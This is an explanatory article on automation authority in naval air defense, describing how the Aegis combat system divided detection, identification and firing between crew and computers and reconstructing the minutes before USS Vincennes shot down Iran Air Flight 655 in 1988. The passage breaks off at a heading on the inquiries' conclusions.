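# Automation authority in air and missile defense: the Vincennes and Patriot shootdowns

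## How an air defense crew decides to fire, and what Aegis automated

Air and missile defense means finding hostile aircraft and missiles in flight and destroying them before they reach a ship, a base or a city. Radars, computers, guns and guided missiles do part of this work, and their share has grown since the 1960s, mainly because fast missiles leave crews very little time. Automation authority is the extent to which a machine's output determines what happens next. A machine may have this authority because it acts by itself, as some short-range naval guns do when a missile comes within range, or because the people at the consoles accept its output as correct and act on it.

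Two sets of shootdowns dominate discussion of automation in air defense. On July 3, 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes, which carried the Aegis combat system, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. In March and April 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, US Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Writers on autonomous weapons often treat these cases together, although the Patriot losses were fratricide, the shooting of one's own or allied forces, and Flight 655 was a civilian aircraft shot down by mistake. The international relations scholars Bode and Watts (2021) argue in *Meaning-less Human Control* that as militaries handed more tasks to machines, the operators of air defense systems went from active control to passive supervision. Whether that describes either case depends on how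 tasks were divided between the operators and the machines.

### The steps from detection to firing

Air defense tasks come in much the same order everywhere. *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a US military specification for warship combat system manuals, lists them for anti-air warfare as detection and entry, tracking and identification, threat evaluation and weapon pairing, and engagement. Engagement means firing on a target, from the order to fire to the intercept.

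Detection starts with a radar echo, which gives a direction and a distance. A single echo can come from a wave or a flock of birds. When echoes keep arriving from positions that fit one moving object, an operator or a computer opens a track, a running record of the object's position, speed and altitude, and gives it a track number. The crew uses that number to identify the object in every later judgment, so confusing two numbers means mistaking one aircraft for another. Successive positions give the object's course and speed, and show whether its bearing (the direction from the ship) stays constant while its range falls, the usual sign that it is heading straight for the ship.

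The crew then has to work out what the object is. They identify it as friendly, hostile or neutral, and classify it as a fighter, airliner, ballistic missile, anti-radiation missile or other type. An anti-radiation missile homes on radar emissions, so it threatens the air defense radar itself. In practice crews treat identification and classification as one question, and the evidence for both is mostly indirect. An aircraft may answer a coded radio query or a spoken warning. It may be flying an airline route at the usual altitude and time. Receivers on the ship may pick up its radar and match the signal to a known type, although a fighter can fly with its radar off. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), Rear Admiral William Fogarty's inquiry into the loss of Flight 655, concluded that only seeing the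 aircraft gives positive proof, and a ship without fighters overhead rarely gets that chance. Crews could enter an unidentified track into the system as "unknown, assumed enemy."

Judging the threat means comparing this evidence with the rules of engagement, the orders that set out when a unit may fire. After an Iraqi aircraft mistakenly attacked the frigate USS Stark in May 1987, revised American rules for the Gulf made clear that captains could fire first if an aircraft showed hostile intent. A crew infers intent from an aircraft's course, speed, altitude and silence on the radio. Fogarty's inquiry considered altitude one of the most useful signs that an aircraft had no hostile intent, and judged that a ship would probably not treat anything above 25,000 feet as a threat.

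Once the crew has settled on a threat, a person or a computer must match it to a weapon, a step that *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)* calls threat-to-weapon pairing. According to *The shield of the fleet* (Watermolen, 2025), an account from the Navy laboratory that tests Aegis, operators on an Aegis ship select the weapon, while the weapon control computers calculate the timing, the intercept point and the firing parameters.

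Authorization and firing come last, and on the Vincennes no missile left the ship until people had taken several steps. The anti-air warfare coordinator gave a "take" order against a track. He worked largely as a console operator because, for the Gulf deployment, the captain had put a more experienced officer, who sat beside the captain, in charge of the air fight. The missile system supervisor asked the coordinator to confirm the order aloud and then pressed a button marked "firing authorize." The captain turned a firing key.

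Much of what happens before that point follows a different principle, which navies call command by negation. Subordinates act on their own judgment unless the commander objects. A captain could not keep up if he had to approve every radio warning and every change of label, so he listens, and his silence counts as consent. He therefore depends on what his subordinates choose to report, with or without automation. General George Crist, then head of US Central Command, wrote in his endorsement of the US Department of Defense inquiry that command by negation had led the Vincennes's captain to rely even more on the information and recommendations of the air warfare adviser beside him.

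### Manual, semi-automatic and automatic operation

Machines can perform any of these steps. On a modern system, the radar and computer do the detecting and tracking whichever mode the crew selects, so the names of the modes mostly describe what happens in the later steps.

| Step | Manual | Semi-automatic | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect and track | Radar and computer, with operators correcting them | Radar and computer | Radar and computer |
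| Identify and classify | Operator | Program proposes a category; an operator can change it | Program, by preset criteria |
| Judge the threat | Operator | Program ranks the tracks; an operator reviews the ranking | Program |
| Assign a weapon | Operator | Program recommends one | Program |
| Authorize | Operator orders the launch | Operator must approve the launch | Launch goes ahead unless an operator stops it |
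| Guide the weapon | Computer | Computer | Computer |

Real systems mix the columns. A crew may classify by hand and leave the weapon assignment to the computer, or the reverse.

Bode and Watts use a finer scale with five levels, adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey. At the first level, a person deliberates about a specific target before attacking. At the second, the person chooses a target from a program's list. At the third, the program selects the target and a person must approve the attack. At the fourth, the program selects the target and a person has a limited time to veto the attack. At the fifth, the program attacks with no human involvement. Manual operation covers the first two levels, semi-automatic operation the third, and automatic operation the last two. Bode and Watts recognize only manual and automatic modes, and they count the third level as automatic because the difference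 between approving and vetoing can disappear in practice. If a system works at machine speed, an operator who nominally approves each shot has time only to stop one.

That argument is partly right, but it overlooks what happens when the crew does nothing. If the crew is distracted, a semi-automatic system holds its fire, while an automatic one shoots. Time pressure does not remove that difference, though a crew's habit of approving whatever appears on the screen might. Patriot, the US Army's ground-based system, has both modes, and its history makes the difference between them a pressing question.

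The mode can also differ from weapon to weapon on one ship, so calling the whole ship "automated" or "manual" says very little about it. *Close-In Weapons Subsystem*, a Navy training text, describes the American close-in gun as a nearly self-contained last defense against missiles that get past a ship's other defenses, with an automatic and a manual setting for air targets. On July 3, 1988, one of the Vincennes's two close-in guns was out of order, and the other was in automatic anti-air mode with a "hold fire" command on. The ship's long-range missiles needed the captain's key.

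### What an IFF reply proves

The query crews rely on most is IFF, identification friend or foe. A ship or battery transmits a radio pulse, and a transponder on the aircraft replies with a code, which aviators call a squawk. Modes I, II and IV are military, and Mode IV is encrypted so that an enemy cannot easily imitate it. Military and civil aircraft share Mode III, and air traffic controllers assign its codes before takeoff. A transponder can also report the aircraft's altitude, known as Mode C, which gives the crew a height reading independent of its own radar.

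A correct Mode IV reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is a friend. A missing reply is weaker evidence that it is an enemy, because there are many other explanations. The transponder may be off or broken, the pilot or ground crew may have set the wrong code, or the equipment that sends the query may be faulty. Airliners carry no military modes, so a crew should expect no reply from one in those modes. A missing IFF reply therefore does not distinguish enemies from neutrals or from friends with faulty equipment.

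IFF replies can also mislead. The U.S. Department of Defense inquiry found that in the months before July 1988, Iranian military aircraft in the Gulf had answered in Modes I, II and III and had at times flown along commercial air routes. On April 18, Iranian F-4 fighters that threatened American ships did not answer in any mode all day. Airliners had changed modes and codes in the middle of a crossing. The inquiry concluded that IFF codes cannot settle whether to fire, and it rated Mode III the least reliable because any aircraft can transmit it.

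On an Aegis cruiser of that period, replies reached the operator by two paths. The ship's command computers interrogated aircraft and attached each reply to a particular track, and the result appeared on the operator's console with the rest of the track's data. An operator could also interrogate by hand through a separate device, the remote control indicator, which accepted replies only from within a band of distance that the operator set, called the range gate. The gate did not follow the aircraft, so if the operator selected a track and left the gate where it was, the device kept accepting replies from the old location after the aircraft had moved on, and another aircraft might be answering from there. The indicator did not link the reply code to the track, so the operator had to make that connection mentally.

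### Why designers automated

During the Second World War, and for a while after it, crews coordinated the parts of a ship's defenses by hand. *Comparison of Combat System Architectures for Future Surface Combatants* (Young, 1992) describes sensors and weapons that worked independently, so integrating them meant training the crew. Radar-directed anti-aircraft weapons ended that arrangement. To steer a missile, the radar has to measure the target, a computer has to predict its path, and the correction has to reach the missile before the prediction is out of date. People calculating by hand and relaying the results by telephone are too slow to do this.

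Anti-ship missiles then gave crews less time to respond. In 1967 Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer Eilat with Soviet-supplied missiles, and Bode and Watts list the sinking among the reasons navies began to worry about reaction time and firepower. A missile that skims the waves stays below the horizon until it is perhaps 15 nautical miles from the ship. At 600 knots, it covers that distance in 90 seconds.

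A trained crew can handle one missile in 90 seconds. A saturation attack, in which the attacker sends more missiles at once than the defenders can handle, is harder. Suppose a crew needs 20 seconds per missile to evaluate it, assign a weapon and order the launch, and can deal with only one at a time. Six missiles that arrive together then take two minutes, and the last one hits 30 seconds before the crew has finished dealing with it. Adding sailors does not help much, because they have to share a limited number of launchers and guidance radars and must talk to each other to avoid shooting at the same target twice. A computer can work out which launcher and radar to use against each target in a fraction of a second.

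Automation went furthest in short-range guns, which have the least time to respond. *Automation and Autonomy in Air Defence Systems Catalogue (v.1)* (Watts and Bode, 2021), the companion to *Meaning-less Human Control*, covers 28 systems. It lists a response time of five to six seconds for Goalkeeper, a Dutch gun that fires 4,200 rounds a minute out to about two kilometers. According to its manufacturer, Goalkeeper automates the whole process from surveillance to destruction, then selects the next target. The French Crotale missile system responds in about six seconds, and its operator can override the software's choice of sensor. Israel's Arrow, which intercepts ballistic missiles, has both a fully automatic mode and one that keeps a person in the loop. Watts and Bode relied heavily on manufacturers' brochures and press reports for such details, and they warn that the rules under which crews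 use the systems are uncertain. A navy does not necessarily use a weapon in the fully automatic mode its brochure describes.

### From the Naval Tactical Data System to Aegis

The US Navy's first large step was the Naval Tactical Data System, which went to sea in the early 1960s. Before it, sailors marked aircraft positions on plotting boards in the combat information center, the room where a warship's crew gathers sensor data and controls the weapons. The new system stored tracks in digital computers, displayed them as standard symbols on consoles, and passed them from ship to ship over a radio data link. Operators still did most of the work of finding and identifying contacts, but many people on several ships could now work from the same set of tracks.

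Watermolen describes the Navy's three missile families of the period, Talos, Terrier and Tartar, as effective in their own roles but largely disconnected from one another, because the Navy had developed them separately. In the late 1960s designers began work on an air defense system for ships that would face a heavier missile threat. Young recounts that this work produced the highly automated Aegis Weapon System. Aegis combined a radar, command computers with displays, a weapon control system, launchers and missiles in one design, and engineers tested nearly all of it together on land before any ship received it. The Navy first deployed it in 1983 on the USS Ticonderoga, a cruiser of the same class as the Vincennes.

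The SPY-1 radar made the rest possible. An older radar turns on its mast and sweeps past each target once every few seconds. SPY-1 is a phased array, with thousands of small elements on fixed flat panels. A computer steers the beam by shifting the timing of the signal across these elements, so the beam can search one part of the sky, check a track elsewhere and return almost at once. Defense Industry Daily's *Serious Dollars for AEGIS Ballistic Missile Defense (BMD)* says SPY-1 can search, track targets and guide missiles at the same time, and can follow more than 100 targets at ranges of over 100 miles.

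Firing the ship's SM-2 missiles requires its radars and computers to work together. In the last stretch of its flight, an SM-2 homes on radar energy reflected from the target, which a separate radar on the ship, called an illuminator, must supply. A cruiser has only a few illuminators, but it can have more missiles than that in the air because the weapon control computers schedule each illuminator to point at the right target during the few seconds it is needed. Another set of computers, called command and decision, merges all the sensors' reports into one file of tracks and supports judgments about identity and threat.

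Operators set much of the system's behavior in advance by entering rules, which the Navy calls doctrine, into its computers. According to *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, these rules adjust and select the system's automated reactions to threats and tactical conditions. Each rule pairs conditions with an action. In an invented example, one rule might automate identification by labeling as hostile any track that approaches from a given sector below 500 feet, faster than 500 knots, without a friendly IFF reply. Another might automate the decision to fire by ordering an engagement of any such track within ten miles.

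With both rules active, no one has to judge the particular aircraft, because someone decided hours or days earlier what kind of aircraft to fire on. Whoever wrote the rule had more time to think than the watch on duty, but had no specific aircraft to assess. A rule also treats everything that meets its conditions the same way, including a damaged friendly jet flying home low and fast with a dead transponder.

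How much of an engagement crews leave to such rules is harder to establish. According to Watts and Bode, Aegis can operate in automatic mode when it defends against cruise missiles, and the Navy's fact file describes it as a total weapon system "from detection to kill." The released text of the U.S. Department of Defense inquiry into the July 3, 1988 shootdown has a heading for the Vincennes's combat systems doctrine but no text beneath it, so it doesn't show which rules were active. Its timeline does show that an officer gave the order, a supervisor pressed the button and the captain turned the key.

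### Consoles, large screens and what Aegis could not do

An operator in an Aegis combat information center worked at a console with a map of tracks and a small panel of text, the character readout. When he selected, or "hooked", a track, the readout showed its number, identity, position, course, speed, altitude, bearing, range and tracking quality, and any IFF replies that the computers had attached to it. Each operator saw the details of the track he had hooked. He shared them by speaking on an internal voice circuit, which everyone else with something to report also used.

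The captain and his senior officers sat before four large screens, each 42 inches square. The screens showed tracks as Naval Tactical Data System symbols, with lines for course and speed, over outlines of the coast and any air lanes an operator had drawn in. An operator could also type a label of up to 24 characters for any track. A typed label, such as a fighter's name, could look as reliable as the radar position next to it, which was measured to a fraction of a mile, even though the label might rest on one sailor's reading of one IFF code. A display can thus make a human guess seem as credible as machine data, which complicates any account in which operators merely approve the machine's classifications.

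The large screens could not show altitude in real time. To get an aircraft's altitude, a crew member had to select ("hook") its track on a console and read the figure, ask someone, or wait for someone to call it out. To tell whether the aircraft was climbing or descending, he had to read the figure twice and remember the first reading.

Aegis also did not recognize types of aircraft. Its SPY-1 radar measured an object's position and movement. The Vincennes's radar operators could not use it to tell a large aircraft from a small one, whichever side faced the ship. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement of the inquiry that nobody had ever advertised the system as able to identify the type of aircraft it tracked, and that this remained a matter for human judgment. He wrote that Aegis offered range, fast reaction, the capacity to track many targets,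 automatic data sharing with other ships, and better displays.

Crowe added that these advantages shrink when a ship is close to an airfield, because a long-range radar gives no extra warning of an aircraft that takes off nearby. Heavy commercial air traffic also made the Persian Gulf a poor fit. Eighteen commercial air routes crossed it and covered at least half of its navigable waters, and in one week of July 1988 at least 1,775 commercial flights passed through the Oman control center. The U.S. Department of Defense inquiry observed that the Navy's tools for sorting friendly from hostile aircraft were designed mainly for the open ocean. It also noted that naval weapons could often engage a target from farther away and sooner than the sensors allowed a crew to judge it.

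A short calculation gives a sense of the time involved. Take an aircraft that flies straight toward a ship at 380 knots, which is 380 nautical miles an hour and an ordinary speed for a climbing airliner or a patrolling fighter. Between 20 and 10 nautical miles from the ship it covers 10 miles:

10 ÷ 380 = 0.0263 hours, and 0.0263 × 3,600 = about 95 seconds.

The radio warnings that American ships broadcast in the Gulf were about fifty words long and took about 20 seconds to say. Two warnings, with a pause after each for an answer, use up more than half of the time. If the aircraft is a fighter with Maverick missiles, which Iran had and which have a range of up to 13 miles, it can fire after the first 66 seconds. If the ship's own missile takes 20 seconds to reach the aircraft, the aircraft comes two miles closer in that time. A captain who wants the intercept at 10 miles therefore has to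 order the launch by 12, which leaves him about 76 seconds, during which somebody also has to read the altitude twice.

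## The seven minutes before the Vincennes fired on Iran Air 655

Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus, took off from Bandar Abbas, on Iran's side of the Strait of Hormuz, at 10:17 a.m. on July 3, 1988. The Navy's logs use Greenwich time, marked with a Z, and record the takeoff at 0647Z. Captain Will Rogers III of the Vincennes turned the firing key at 0654:05Z. The U.S. Department of Defense inquiry reconstructed the minutes in between from the ship's computer tapes and the crew's memories, which conflict on the aircraft's IFF replies, its speed and whether it was climbing.

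### The morning of July 3

American warships were escorting Kuwaiti tankers during the war between Iran and Iraq, and their crews had learned from the Iraqi attack on the Stark how dangerous it could be to hold fire. Their orders for the Gulf included the line "We do not want, nor intend, to absorb a first attack." Airliners and the Iranian air force shared the airfield at Bandar Abbas, and fighters from there had already flown against American ships. On April 18, during American strikes on Iranian oil platforms, eleven F-4s took off from Bandar Abbas. One of them ignored repeated warnings and kept closing on USS Wainwright, which fired missiles and damaged the plane.

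On June 25 Iran moved at least one F-14 fighter, and perhaps as many as three, to Bandar Abbas. F-14s flew a patrol from the airfield every day through July 2, and the last two patrols began at 0700Z, close to the time Flight 655 took off. On July 2 USS Halsey warned an F-14 away. Ships had received intelligence warnings to expect Iranian retaliation for recent Iraqi successes, possibly over the July 4 weekend, and reports that Iran was training pilots for suicide missions. The F-14 is built to fight other aircraft, and the Navy had no record of Iran bombing anything with one, but it had told the Vincennes crew that Iran could modify the F-14 to carry bombs.

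The Vincennes had never been in combat before that morning. At 0615Z the ship's helicopter reported that small boats of Iran's Revolutionary Guard had fired on it. The Vincennes and the frigate USS Elmer Montgomery closed on the boats at high speed and opened fire at 0643Z, four minutes before the airliner took off. During the fight the Vincennes entered Iranian territorial waters. At 0650Z a round jammed in the forward gun, and the officer directing the surface battle used full rudder at 30 knots to turn the ship so that the rear gun could fire on the boats. Books and loose equipment fell from the consoles in the combat information center.

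### The tapes and the witnesses

The ship's radar, command and weapon control computers recorded their data on magnetic tape. Analysts at the Navy's weapons laboratory in Dahlgren, Virginia, used the tapes to recover the airliner's track second by second, along with most operators' button presses. They could not recover data from the display system, so nobody knows which tracks the captain, the air warfare adviser beside him and the tactical action officer selected on their consoles.

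Separate recorders captured the radio warnings word for word. The inquiry's list of recorded circuits does not include internal circuits 15 and 16, which the crew used to tell each other what the aircraft was and what it was doing. The account of what they said, and when, therefore rests largely on testimony they gave days later. The table sets the aircraft's recorded flight beside the main events on the ship, with ranges in nautical miles and speeds in knots.

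| Time | Range | Altitude (feet) | Speed | On the Vincennes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0647Z | 47 | 900 | – | An operator labels the track "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 0648Z | 44 | 2,500 | 232 | The track number changes from 4474 to 4131 |
| 0649Z | 40 | 4,000 | 303 | First radio warning |
| 0650Z | 34 | 6,160 | 334 | Report of Mode II-1100; "F-14" tag |
| 0651Z | 29 | 7,000 | 353 | Request to engage at 20 miles; "possible COMAIR" |
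| 0652Z | 22 | 9,200 | 360 | Captain holds fire as the aircraft reaches 20 miles |
| 0653Z | 16 | 11,230 | 371 | Reports of descent reach the captain late in this minute |
| 0654:00Z | 12 | 12,370 | 380 | Captain turns the key five seconds later |
| 0654:22Z | 10 | 12,950 | 385 | First missile leaves the launcher |
| 0654:43Z | 8 | 13,500 | 383 | Intercept |

The altitudes come from both the ship's radar and the airliner's transponder, whose reports rose steadily to 12,900 feet three seconds before the missiles struck. The crew could have learned little from the speeds, because an Airbus normally climbs at 350 to 370 knots and Iranian F-14s patrolled at 350 to 400.

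### 0647Z to 0649Z: the first label and a new number

The radar first detected the aircraft over the runway. An operator selected the track and, as it crossed the coast, identified it as "unknown, assumed enemy." A standing order of the American task force required that label for every track originating in Iran, including the ten civilian flights due to leave Bandar Abbas that day.

No computer program assigned the label. The report published in 1988 omitted the section on the ship's automated rules, but a less redacted copy released later restores most of it. The identification rule in that section applied to tracks above 55,000 feet moving faster than 1,150 knots, which excludes any Airbus.

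The "assumed enemy" label meant that the crew started by presuming the aircraft hostile and needed evidence to conclude otherwise. It did not by itself permit the ship to fire, because the rules of engagement required positive identification first, unless an aircraft committed a hostile act or showed hostile intent. Admiral Crowe argued in his endorsement that the crew would probably have acted no differently if nobody had called the aircraft an F-14, because it would still have been an assumed enemy.

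The identification supervisor, who worked the IFF equipment, checked the airline schedule at his console when the track appeared. The schedule that the task force had sent its ships listed Flight 655 for 0620Z, but the airliner had left 27 minutes late. Meanwhile, several people in the room believed they had heard the ship's signals intelligence space report that fighters had taken off. Some remembered F-14s and one remembered an F-4. A man on duty in that space denied making any such report. The inquiry still thought the space had probably given the alert, and noted that the crew believed it had.

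In the same two minutes, the aircraft's track number changed. The Vincennes's computers first assigned it 4474 and transmitted it under that number over Link 11, the radio data link the ships used to share tracks. At 0648Z the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles to the northeast, reported the same aircraft as 4131, and the Vincennes's system switched to that number.

At 0649Z the Vincennes began broadcasting warnings on two distress frequencies, one military and one international. It made eight calls in all, but only the three on the international frequency had much chance of reaching an airliner. The inquiry concluded that the pilot probably was not listening to that frequency, because he was busy with the climb and talking to two sets of air traffic controllers. He would also have had to work out that the calls were meant for him, because they gave an aircraft's course, speed and sometimes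 altitude or position, but not the transponder code that the tower had assigned to Flight 655.

### 0650Z: Mode II-1100

The identification supervisor then announced over the internal circuit that the aircraft was answering in Mode II, a military mode, with code 1100, and was a possible F-14. Earlier intelligence had associated that code with Iranian F-14s. Airbus had never delivered an airliner with Mode II equipment, and Flight 655 transmitted only one code, Mode III-6760, from takeoff until the missiles hit it.

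The supervisor had interrogated the aircraft by hand, using the remote control indicator with its fixed range gate. He selected the track as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The symbol on his screen moved toward the ship, but the gate stayed over the airfield. By 0650Z the airliner was 34 miles from the ship, 13 miles closer than the runway, so any reply he received through the gate would have come from something else near Bandar Abbas.

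A military aircraft parked there would normally have been too far away and too low for its signal to reach the ship. But that morning a layer of air over the sea was bending radio waves along the surface, an effect called ducting that can carry a signal well past the horizon. The inquiry concluded that the reply could have come from an F-14, an F-4 or a C-130 transport on the ground. Nobody has identified the aircraft. In his endorsement, General Crist accepted that the signal was real and noted that the crew received it only once.

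The ship's computers had meanwhile been interrogating air tracks in Modes I, II and III every minute, under the automated rule in force. For this track, the tapes contain Mode III-6760 and no Mode II. An operator could have compared the hand reading with the computer's entry on his own console. The tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who reported on tracks over the internal circuit, came closest to doing this. He interrogated the aircraft again after the announcement and got only a Mode III reply, but continued to believe it was an F-14.

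Two others, an air controller and the anti-air warfare coordinator, later said they had also seen Mode II-1100. The controller said he saw it on his console's character readout, but the tapes show it did not appear there. He also remembered the Mode III code as 6675, the same wrong number the identification supervisor remembered. People who remember the same wrong number most likely heard it from one another, so these two accounts add little to the supervisor's.

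After the announcement, an operator typed "F-14" beside the track on the ship's large screen, the tactical information coordinator reported it by radio as an F-14, and the air warfare adviser told the task force commander that one was inbound. All three statements came from a single unconfirmed reading within about a minute, but someone who started following the track late might have taken them for independent evidence.

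### 0651Z: a request to fire and a doubt

When the aircraft was at 28 miles, the air warfare adviser told Rear Admiral Anthony Less, the task force commander, that the Vincennes intended to fire at 20 miles unless the F-14 turned away, and asked whether he agreed. Less agreed and told the ship to warn the aircraft first. The data link receiver on his flagship was not working, so he could check the ship's reasoning but could not look at the track himself to catch an error in what the ship told him.

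The ship's warnings in this minute were inconsistent. On the military frequency, an operator addressed an "Iranian fighter" at 7,000 feet. On the international frequency, another operator addressed an "unidentified aircraft" at the same altitude and said its identity was unknown.

At about the same time, one officer challenged the label. He saw the aircraft climbing slowly through 8,000 or 9,000 feet, jumped up and said "possible COMAIR," Navy shorthand for commercial air traffic, to Captain Rogers and the air warfare adviser. Rogers raised a hand to show that he had heard. The timeline does not show that either of them asked anyone to follow up, and the "F-14" tag stayed on the screen.

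Rogers had only weak reasons to discount the suggestion. He believed that airliners in the Gulf stayed close to the centerline of their route, and this aircraft was three to four miles to one side. The airway was 20 miles wide there, so Flight 655 was well inside it, but the air warfare adviser's screen showed the airway as a line with no width. Rogers had his own screen and selected track on the boats, which he considered the more immediate danger, so he depended on the adviser's spoken account of the air picture.

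### 0652Z and 0653Z: the climb that the crew called a descent

The aircraft reached 20 miles without turning, but Rogers did not fire. According to Crist, the adviser had asked to engage at that point, and Rogers held off because the ship had detected no radar signal that would confirm the aircraft was a fighter. He agreed to illuminate it with fire control radar, which can warn off a military pilot whose plane has a radar detector, but airliners normally don't carry one.

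Until then, the altitudes given in the ship's own warnings had risen from 4,000 feet to 7,000, 9,000 and then 10,000, closely matching the tapes. The operator who spoke on the military frequency later testified that the aircraft had reached 12,000 feet at 25 miles and begun to descend between 25 and 20 miles. In the recordings, however, he reads out higher altitudes as the aircraft comes closer, and at 0652Z he was reading his console correctly.

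The inquiry found that the captain received correct ranges and altitudes until about 0653:45Z, when the aircraft was some 15 miles away. The tactical information coordinator then began reporting, falsely, that it was descending. He had been using every gap on the circuit to update the senior officers because he feared that the boats were distracting them, and toward the end he was shouting. He said he reported the descent at 11 miles, possibly at 10, and at nine. The report at nine miles came as the missiles left the ship, so it cannot have affected the decision to fire. Crowe estimated that 20 to 30 seconds passed between the first report of descent and that decision.

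The air warfare adviser passed the reports to Rogers as fact without consulting the character readout in front of him, which would have shown the altitude rising. He testified that he had worked with these men, considered them reliable and had no reason to doubt them.

### 0654Z: the steps of the launch

The crew fired the missiles manually, and the Aegis firing procedure delayed them for more than a minute. Under the captain's standing orders, only he and the tactical action officer could release weapons. The air warfare adviser could recommend firing but not order it.

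The launch also needed actions at two other consoles. Between 0652Z and the end of 0653Z, the missile system supervisor pressed a button requesting an illuminator at least five times. The system rejected the requests because the anti-air warfare coordinator had not completed the authorization sequence. The coordinator pressed "engage" without choosing a weapon, and his console displayed "select weapon." He pressed "assign," then "engage" again, and got the same message. He was still working through the sequence as 0654Z began. The inquiry noted that he had not finished the formal qualification for his post, although the captain had certified him.

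At 0654:05Z Rogers turned the firing key. At roughly the same time, the pilot of Flight 655 reported to Bandar Abbas that he was passing 12,000 feet. The missile system supervisor got the coordinator's spoken confirmation of the "take" order and pressed "firing authorize." The first missile left the forward launcher at 0654:22Z, and the other followed one second later. The ship's radars and computers then guided both missiles automatically. They hit Flight 655 at 0654:43Z, eight miles from the ship. The airliner was still in its airway and 500 feet below its assigned altitude.

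### Where the descent could have come from

The crew's version of the flight lasted for several days. A message from the Vincennes that evening described an F-14 at 7,800 feet, descending at 445 knots (512 miles an hour) and transmitting Mode II-1100. Crowe's first public account was similar. He described a plane diving at between 7,000 and 9,000 feet and flying at more than 500 miles an hour, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, which compared his account with Fogarty's findings.

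Thirty-three seconds after the missiles hit the aircraft, its wreckage fell through 7,800 feet. The inquiry used this to explain why the ship's air control supervisor testified to remembering 7,800 feet at a range of six miles. Several others also remembered altitudes between 7,000 and 8,000 feet and placed them before the launch. They may have recalled a true reading but dated it a minute or more too early.

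Before the launch, the tactical information coordinator reported that the aircraft was descending, though no console showed this. The inquiry suggested that he had called out only ranges, which his listeners took for altitudes, or that he had misread his console and swapped the two figures. The reported figures support this. According to Crist, they had the aircraft losing 1,000 feet for every mile it flew, and it would seem to descend at that rate if listeners took ranges of "eleven, ten, nine" miles for thousands of feet. The explanation fits less well with the coordinator's testimony that he had believed the altitude was falling. Crist favored a psychological account, in which the coordinator, under stress and certain of an attack, reported what he expected to see.

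### The track-number hypothesis

Rogers later offered another explanation, that some of his crew had been reading data from a different aircraft. *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (Dotterway, 1992), a master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, supports this explanation. Dotterway interviewed Rogers and used regression and correlation to compare the recorded data with the altitudes, ranges and speeds that witnesses remembered. She concluded that the crew's most significant mistake was failing to tell two aircraft apart, and that stress mattered less than the inquiry had supposed.

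The hypothesis depends on the change of track number at 0648Z. For about a minute before that, the airliner had been track 4474 on the Vincennes. At 0651Z the British destroyer HMS Manchester, outside the strait and about 150 miles from the incident, joined the data link and used 4474 for a friendly strike aircraft over the Gulf of Oman. From then on, an operator on the Vincennes who called up 4474, thinking it was still the airliner, would have seen the course, speed and altitude of a military jet more than 100 miles away.

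The tapes show that at least one operator did call it up, selecting 4474 at another console for five seconds at 0652Z. His readout would have shown an aircraft 110 miles to the southeast, at 11,900 feet and 448 knots. Those figures resemble some of the crew's mistaken memories of the airliner. The identification supervisor remembered a speed of 445 knots and the man making the calls on the international frequency remembered 450, though the airliner's recorded speed before the intercept never passed 385. The operator who remembered 12,000 feet at 25 miles was off by 3,600 feet for the airliner but within 100 feet of the other aircraft's altitude.

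Fogarty's inquiry dismissed the hypothesis in a single paragraph, finding that no "track crossover" had occurred because no two aircraft had carried the same number on the link at the same time. That is true as far as the timeline shows, but the hypothesis requires only that one aircraft had the number first and another had it later. The public could not easily see this gap in the reasoning in 1988 because the published version, which Dotterway used, omitted the entries about the Manchester. It kept the five-second selection, so 4474 reappeared 110 miles away without explanation.

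The timing is a more serious objection. Track 4474 disappeared from the Vincennes's system 40 seconds after the operator selected it. Even if he selected it in the last second of 0652Z, it was gone by about 0653:45Z, when the inquiry placed the last correct report to the captain. The descent reports that reached Rogers came after that, when no one could have been reading them from 4474. They also gave ranges of 11, 10 and nine miles, which were the airliner's. The tactical information coordinator, who made the reports, remembered that the track number had changed while the aircraft was still more than 30 miles away, so he at least knew about the change.

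Some uncertainty remains because the tapes do not cover the three senior officers' consoles. The timeline also gives only one altitude for the strike aircraft, which is not enough to show whether it was descending. On this evidence, a mix-up of numbers could explain the speed of about 445 knots and some memories of a descent around 0652Z, but it does not explain the reports in the last half-minute before Rogers turned the key.

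### The same aircraft seen from USS Sides

The frigate Sides, which did not have Aegis, tracked Flight 655 for nearly its whole flight. Soon after the aircraft left Bandar Abbas, the ship's tactical action officer ordered a fire control radar to lock on to it as a precaution, and the crew reported over the data link that the ship's weapons were on target.

Her captain then judged the aircraft no threat. He gave four reasons: its path would not bring it close to his ship, an F-14 had little ability to attack ships, nobody had detected a fighter's radar, and earlier flights had set a precedent. He noted an altitude of 11,000 feet and turned his attention to an Iranian patrol plane in the west. His second reason suggests he accepted that the aircraft might be an F-14, as he had heard from the Vincennes, but still saw no cause to fire.

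Some of the Sides's crew did reject it. One man challenged the aircraft by radio, read its altitude as 7,000 feet and its Mode III code as 6707, and concluded that it was a "Haj" flight, the crews' name for Iran Air's regular service across the Gulf. A second man remembered the same conclusion and said the two of them had told the tactical action officer, who did not recall hearing it. An observer described growing excitement in the ship's combat information center, with people yelling about commercial air. Their memories were imperfect too, since the actual code was 6760, but they remembered a civil code and a climbing aircraft.

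The crew of the Sides, using older equipment, had the same altitude and the same type of code as the Vincennes's computers. They were better placed to use this information because the aircraft was crossing their field of view, while it was steadily approaching the Vincennes on a nearly constant bearing. They were also not in a gun battle, and nobody on board had announced a Mode II reply. Late in 0653Z, the Sides broadcast the last warning on the international frequency. It included the aircraft's Mode III code, which the pilot could have recognized as his own.

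The Vincennes received orders to take tactical control of the Sides about three minutes before the launch, so the Vincennes's captain had control of both ships when he fired. The timeline shows no message telling him that the Sides's captain thought the aircraft was harmless or that some of the Sides's crew thought it was an airliner.

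## What the inquiries concluded about the Vincennes

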